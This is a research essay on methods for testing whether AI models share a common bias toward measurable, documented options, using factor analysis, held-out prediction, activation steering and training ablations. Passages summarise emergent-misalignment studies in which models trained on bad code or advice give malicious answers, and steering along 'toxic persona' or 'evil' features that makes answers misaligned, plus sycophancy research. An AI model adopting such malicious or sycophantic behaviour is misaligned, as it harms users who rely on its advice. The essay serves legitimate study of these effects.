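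Better measures gave similar results. *Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov, 2015) reported tests of seven biases in 243 students, and all but one of the tests had a reliability above 0.70. Between tests this reliable, a true correlation of 0.5 should appear as at least 0.35, yet every correlation was below 0.20. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* found that ten biases were largely unrelated among 3,346 people, and the researchers decided against combining them into an index.

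Results also depend on which questions researchers choose. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, wrote two versions of a survey covering 13 tasks and gave them to 1,279 people. The versions produced noticeably different factors, although they were supposed to measure the same biases. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, could combine six decision tasks into one general measure, but two factors fitted better once they added four tests of bias. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 41 biases in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* and still consider it an open question whether there is one factor or several.

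None of this work measured a preference for legible options, and AI models don't acquire habits the way people do. But it is a reason to be cautious about a hypothesis that groups many tendencies together because they fit the same description. Psychologists can describe all the biases they study as mental shortcuts, yet people who show one bias are barely more likely than others to show another.

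### Capability and family resemblance

The opposite danger with AI models is that almost all measurements of them may correlate with each other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The paper also introduced tests designed to measure abilities that the benchmarks miss, but across ten models, average scores on these tests still correlated at 0.86 with average benchmark scores.

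General capability could therefore pose as a legibility factor. If stronger models were better at working out what a phrase such as "almost certain" is worth, their tilts would be smaller in every field, and the tendencies would correlate for that reason alone. Researchers can remove the influence of capability, C, with a partial correlation:

r₁₂ after removing C = (r₁₂ − r₁C × r₂C) / √[(1 − r₁C²)(1 − r₂C²)]

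Suppose two tendencies have a correlation of 0.40 with each other and each has a correlation of −0.60 with capability. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.40 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.06, so capability explains nearly all of the connection. But controlling for capability could also hide a real common cause. If practice on checkable tasks both improves benchmark scores and creates the tilt, controlling for those scores would remove part of the tilt. A researcher should report the correlations with and without the correction.

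*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), the largest existing comparison, tested 45 models for eight biases. It used 220 decision scenarios that psychologists helped to write and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Each model's resistance score for a bias is the share of its answers that didn't show that bias. Larger models generally scored higher. The study compared the biases one at a time and did not analyse whether they share a factor, but its table of scores allows a rough check.

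Resistance to anchoring and resistance to availability bias, the tendency to judge risks by vivid examples, have a correlation of about 0.56 across the 45 models and about 0.90 across seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If models differed mainly in their legibility tilt, the correlation should be negative. A model with this tilt might be more easily swayed by an anchor, since an anchor is a number, but less easily swayed in availability questions, which set something like a friend's story of an emergency landing against the safety record of flying. Capability is the likely reason for the positive correlation, as larger models tended to resist both biases. Capability could still be masking a smaller legibility tilt, and nobody rated these options blind. Capability also doesn't improve every score. Qwen2.5's resistance to judging people by stereotypes was 0.500 with 3 billion parameters and 0.405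 with 72 billion.

The 45 models are also not independent cases, since 23 are versions of Qwen or Meta's Llama, or descend from them. Counting related models separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, if 45 models formed nine families of five, and tilts within a family had a correlation of 0.6, they would provide about as much information about the average tilt as 13 unrelated models, since 45/(1 + 4 × 0.6) is 13.2. A developer could avoid this problem by training many small models with different random starting points, text and raters, as Itzhak and colleagues did on a small scale, but small models may not behave like the ones that schools consult.

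Researchers can't simply reuse existing sets of bias tests. Knipper and colleagues chose their biases because they are common and well established in people, and *CogBias* (2026), which groups biases into four families, also takes them from psychology. Neither sorts options by how easily they can be measured, documented and standardised, so researchers who found a factor in the scores would have to reinterpret it afterwards.

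### Predicting tendencies left out of the fit

A much harder test is to predict results that played no part in finding the factor. The researcher could fit 15 of the 20 tendencies, estimate how strongly each AI model responds to legibility, and then predict its tilt on the other five:

predicted tilt = s × L

L is the blind raters' judgement of how much more legible one option is than the other, and s is the AI model's tilt, in percentage points, per unit of L across the 15 fitted tendencies. This is a stricter test than the one-factor model, where loadings can take any value, because the raters' judgements must predict which tendencies will be large.

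A rival factor, such as how fashionable each option sounds, can be rated separately and used to make competing predictions. For example, a family might be choosing between a care home with high inspection scores and one that describes itself as a community built around the person. The first home might be rated 2 units more legible and 1 unit less fashionable. If an AI model has so far leaned towards options by 1.5 points per unit of legibility, or by 2 points per unit of fashion if fashion is the explanation, then legibility predicts a tilt of 3 points towards the first home and fashion predicts a tilt of 2 points towards the second. If the actual tilt is 2.5 points towards the first home, the legibility prediction is off by 0.5 points and the fashion prediction by 4.5.

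Predicting all five directions correctly could be luck, since coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing the same. A larger set of held-out tendencies would be better, and it should include many choices on which legibility and its rivals disagree. The researcher should then compare the squared errors, which reflect size as well as direction. If legibility and fashion both have a real influence, the researcher should test whether adding legibility to fashion makes the predictions more accurate.

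Predicting one shopping tendency from three others is easy, since a model could have learned all four from shopping sites. A fairer test of a general tilt is to leave out all the medical tendencies and predict them from s, estimated from the other fields. The researcher should also set aside whole families of AI models while deciding how to score the tendencies, so that data from closely related models can't help to predict a model's tendencies.

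Swapping the values of s between models would then help to separate a common sign from a common factor. If another model's s predicts a model's tilts in medicine as well as its own s does, the models may all lean towards legible options, but a model that leans further in one field doesn't lean further in others. If its own s predicts them clearly better, some difference between models carries over from field to field.

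That difference could still consist of 500 small habits, if most of them favour legible options. To find out whether the tendencies share a single source, researchers have to change the suspected source, either by altering the training or by steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs), and then run the battery again. If they do share one, all the tendencies should move, and one with a loading of 0.8 should move twice as far, in standard deviations, as one with a loading of 0.4.

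## Looking for a shared direction inside a model

Steering a model, by changing its internal activity, can test whether its preferences for ratings, certificates and trial data have a shared source. If one change shifts all three together, and other changes of the same size don't, the preferences probably share some internal mechanisms.

### Finding a direction and testing it

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A direction is a list of the same length that specifies how much to raise or lower each activation.

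One simple way of finding a direction, which Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested on four models, starts from pairs of prompts that differ in a single property. For instance, one might end with an answer that flatters the user and the other with an honest answer. The researcher records the activations, h, for both kinds of prompt and subtracts the averages:

v = average h (flattering) − average h (honest)

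If the first two numbers in the list average 3 and 1 for flattering answers, and 1 and 2 for honest ones, the direction begins with 2 and −1. The alternative is to train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart:

P(flattering) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Training sets the weights and the constant b, and the list of weights, w, is the direction.

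Steering then adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model flatter more, and a negative α less. The size of α sets the strength of the intervention.

Steering is necessary because a classifier can succeed on information that the model never uses. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks depending on whether a loss is still on paper or has been settled. They built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that also distinguished open from settled outcomes in new prompts. They then steered Google's Gemma 3 4B along it while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median bet didn't change at any steering strength. At a strength of 50, the average bet rose by about 7 francs when they added the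 direction and by about 12 when they subtracted it. If the direction controlled betting, one change would have raised the average and the other would have lowered it.

### One direction can change many behaviours

The best evidence that a single direction can have wide effects comes from research on malicious behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

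To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they steered the 1,000 that had become most active after the training. The most effective was one they called the "toxic persona" feature, because it normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious responses, and subtracting it made the badly trained versions behave better.

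Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and training on bad advice in one field strengthens a character who would behave badly in all of them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that training would work this way because moving the whole model towards an "evil" character reduces its errors on the training examples faster than learning the narrow habit does. Researchers can also find such characters without training the model on bad examples. They generate answers that show a trait and answers that don't, then subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first. They call the difference a persona vector.

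*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the effect can be. Models answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another model graded the answers. Training Gemma 3 27B on harmful advice made at most 35% of its answers misaligned. Steering a well-behaved version along one feature, which responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil", made 62% of its answers misaligned, while no more than 10% were incoherent. On three other models, steering along features picked at random from those that training had shifted most made only 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned on average.

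This shows that one direction can change answers on many subjects, but not that a direction for legibility exists. Models could learn the villain as a single character because stories contain many villains, whose cruelty, dishonesty and ambition tend to appear together. Nobody has checked whether models have also learned a character, perhaps an auditor, who always prefers ratings, certificates and trial data.

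Even misalignment involves more than one direction. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features that Vetter and colleagues found produced megalomania, rigid views about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with a user who is wrong and praising the user, are functionally independent in models. Favouring legible options could also turn out to be several independent behaviours.

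### What happened in CogBias

*CogBias* is the existing work closest to a test of shared bias. It looked for directions behind four families of bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The judgement family includes anchoring, and the information-processing family includes preferring whichever item comes first. The social family covers stereotypes, and the response family covers habits such as choosing the first answer in a survey.

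The first classifiers were more than 99% accurate at telling biased prompts from neutral ones. They were about as accurate at the earliest layer, before the model had processed the text much, which was suspicious. The neutral prompts contained an extra instruction, such as to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, and the classifiers had learned to detect it.

The redesigned prompts came in two versions, with guidance of the same length about the same mental shortcut. One encouraged the model to trust the shortcut and the other warned against it. The new classifiers averaged 97.8%, which the paper presents as evidence that they had detected the biases themselves. But the wording still differed, since one version described earlier examples as reliable and the other as unreliable. For social bias, Llama's best classifier was at layer 2 of 80, so it too may have been detecting the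 guidance instead of the bias.

Subtracting the learned directions reduced biased answers by 26% to 32% at the best settings. The researchers then repeated the steering with 100 random directions of the same length. The table shows the average change in the share of biased answers for both kinds of direction at a strength of 1.5.

| Family of bias | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
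|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

Averaged over the eight cases, the random directions achieved about 94% of the reduction. They did better than the learned directions in three cases, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. Directions at right angles to the learned ones, which share no component with them, did about as well.

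The researchers also tested each family's direction on the other three families. On average, a direction lowered the share of biased answers by 0.14 in its own family and by 0.13 in the others. For example, a direction learned from anchoring also reduced stereotyping. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because random directions, which have no connection with either bias, worked nearly as well. The simplest explanation is that a hard enough push in any direction disrupts the model's usual answers, including the biased ones. *CogBias* acknowledges this explanation but argues that the learned directions have a small advantage.

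A disrupted model can also look unbiased without reasoning any better. An answer counts as socially biased if it makes a definite judgement where the right response is "Cannot be determined", so a garbled answer might count as unbiased. In a preliminary test on simple questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell to zero at strengths of 1 and above, but most of the best settings used strengths between 1.6 and 3.

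The paper reports that steering barely affected Llama on 25 standard benchmarks, but that check used a strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5% to 9%. The check on Qwen's judgement biases used a strength of 2.2, and Qwen's benchmark scores fell by an average of 19 percentage points. These results show that an effect on many biases is weak evidence for a common cause when random pushes have the same effect, though they don't rule out a common cause.

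### The equivalent test for legibility

A researcher would need an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and would first have to find that its advice on several kinds of question favours options that can be measured, documented and standardised. The researcher would then derive a direction from shopping choices alone. Each choice should be between two products with equally good evidence, a laboratory score for one and a long-term owner's account for the other. The scored product should come first half the time.

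The choice of contrast matters because any competent model can distinguish a score from an anecdote, so a direction that separates the two descriptions would show only that the model had processed the text. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several contrasts using two gambling tasks, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon before it bursts. Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed how models described themselves in questionnaires, but never clearly changed how they gambled. Directions built from instructions to take risks changed the gambling in most cases, but only 32% of that effect remained after the researchers removed cues such as a general pull towards larger quantities.

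The most effective directions came from the model's own choices, and these changed its gambling in every case. To build one for legibility, the researcher would record the activations just before each answer and subtract the average for choices of the less legible product from the average for choices of the more legible one. But the directions Kocielnik and colleagues built this way kept only 7% of their effect when taken from one gambling task and applied to the other, even though both tasks are supposed to measure risk-taking. A direction learned from shopping could easily do nothing in hiring, and if directions learned from hiring and medicine also failed to transfer, the case for a shared direction would be weak.

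The researcher would then steer the model while it chooses between job applicants, public policies and medical treatments. A useful measure is the swing:

swing = tilt when adding the direction − tilt when subtracting it

Suppose adding the shopping direction raises the hiring tilt from 5 points to 8 and subtracting it lowers the tilt to 2, a swing of 6 points. If the push merely disrupted the model, the tilt might fall to 2 whether the direction was added or subtracted, a swing of zero. *CogBias* compared the sizes of reductions instead, so it couldn't distinguish a shared direction from disruption as easily.

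Random directions of the same length show how large a swing can arise by chance. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. If random directions gave hiring swings averaging zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, a swing of 6 points would count. The researcher can also shuffle the labels on the shopping choices and build a direction from the shuffled labels, as Raj did. This checks that the result depends on which product was the legible one.

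Random directions aren't enough as controls, however. In one experiment on a Qwen model in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the intended direction had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three structured directions included for comparison scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A legibility direction must therefore be tested against directions for fashionable language and for caution, built in the same way from choices that differ in those respects.

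The shared direction also has to be distinguished from a direction for liking an option in general. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) learned such a general direction from Gemma 3 27B's choices between thousands of pairs of tasks. They added it to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other. Depending on the sign, the model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, while a random direction had no effect. A direction learned from the products a model chose may partly reflect this general liking.

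The researcher can remove any such overlap before steering. If u is the direction for fashionable language, scaled to a length of 1, the remainder is

v − (v·u)u

If the hiring swing is still 5 of the original 6 points after this step, fashion explains little of the effect. If the swing drops to 1, the supposed legibility direction mostly represented fashion.

Measuring the angle between two directions can't replace steering. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy by steering models towards roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The directions for these roles were nearly at right angles to one built specifically for sycophancy, but they had 68% of its effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Separate directions for ratings and for certificates could likewise feed into the same later step. Random directions also reduced sycophancy on Qwen, so some of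 the similarity on that model may again have come from disruption. Across the seven behaviours Raj studied, the angle between two directions only modestly predicted whether steering one behaviour would change the other.

General ability has to be tested at the same steering strength that produces the effect. Raj chose each setting using one set of questions, then tested it unchanged on new ones. When accuracy on three benchmarks was allowed to fall by at most one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover. For advice, the most important of these abilities is the use of evidence. A model steered away from legible options should still favour a treatment backed by a large trial over one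 that a colleague vaguely remembers working.

If the shopping direction passed all these tests in hiring, policy and medicine, it could be used to change many tendencies, but the model might still not rely on it in normal use. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at making Qwen and Gemma 2 malicious failed to fix versions that harmful training had made malicious in several fields. So the researcher should also delete the direction from the unsteered model's activations at every layer. If this shrinks the existing tilts in all the fields, and deleting a random direction leaves them unchanged, the model was probably using the shopping direction in normal use.

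### Removing one source from training

Steering can't show where a shared direction came from. To find out, a developer would have to change one of the suspected sources in training, such as rewards based on a rubric. The developer would train copies of a model with all, half or none of the usual rubric rewards, and replace whatever was missing with other practice that leaves general ability about the same. Each version needs several copies with different random seeds, to average out chance. The result for each tendency can be written as

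tilt = a + c × R

R is the share of rubric rewards kept. For each tendency, c is how much it depends on those rewards, and a is what remains without them. If the 20 tendencies in a battery average 4 points with all the rewards and 1 point with none, and nearly every c is positive, the rewards are a common cause of most of the tilt. If only the tendencies in medicine fall when the rewards are removed, the rewards explain those tendencies and the rest have other causes.

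The advice may not change in proportion to the share of rubric rewards. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, misaligned answers did not appear until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Removing half the rubric rewards could therefore leave the advice unchanged, even if removing them all would change it a great deal. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, too few to produce misaligned answers, so measuring a known legibility direction might detect a change that doesn't yet show in the advice.

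All the tendencies could also fall together without a shared direction if the model had learned a separate habit from the rubrics in each of 20 fields. To check, the developer could use rubric rewards in a single field, such as coding, and see whether the tilt spreads to advice about jobs and treatments. Wang and colleagues found this kind of spread in OpenAI's o3-mini, which became misaligned more broadly after reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers in one narrow field.

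Retraining the model is a weaker test than leaving the rewards out. Wang and colleagues used fewer than 200 examples of secure code to almost completely reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code, so the retraining had suppressed the wider behaviour without fully undoing its source.

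Training without rubric rewards may not remove the direction either. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors change most early in pretraining and keep developing after that. If a legibility direction forms just as early, rubric rewards could make a model use it more without having created it. A copy trained without those rewards would then give more balanced advice, but steering along the direction could bring back the bias towards legible options.

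The obvious way to test whether any such preference comes from pretraining text is to find the documents that activate the direction most, perhaps audits and evaluation reports, and train on more or fewer of them. Vetter and colleagues did this for malice, using a million web pages. The pages they retrieved were full of villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably make models malicious, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from them did. The form of the text seems to matter as well as its subject, so a null result with audit reports wouldn't rule out pretraining text as the cause.

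### What outsiders can't test

The companies behind the leading closed models let users see answers but not activations, as Kocielnik and colleagues note. Outsiders therefore can't derive a direction from these models, steer them or delete anything from them. *CogBias* measured the biases of GPT-4o mini, for example, but left it out of the steering experiments for this reason. Outsiders also can't use a direction from an open model instead, since classifiers trained on Llama's activations did no better than chance on Qwen's.

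The training test is even harder to run on a closed model. Some companies let customers train a closed model further on their own examples, which could show whether a new reward increases the tilt, but customers can't remove a reward that the company has already used. Open weights solve only part of this problem. Vetter and colleagues had to use a substitute collection of web pages because the developers of the four models they studied hadn't disclosed the training data.

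Developers face none of these obstacles. Wang and colleagues worked at OpenAI and steered GPT-4o itself, so a company could run both tests on the model that a head teacher consults and publish the results. Until one does, outsiders can measure whether a closed model's tendencies point the same way and whether they change together from one version to the next. But a new version usually differs from the old one in many ways, so if the tendencies did change together, outsiders couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible.
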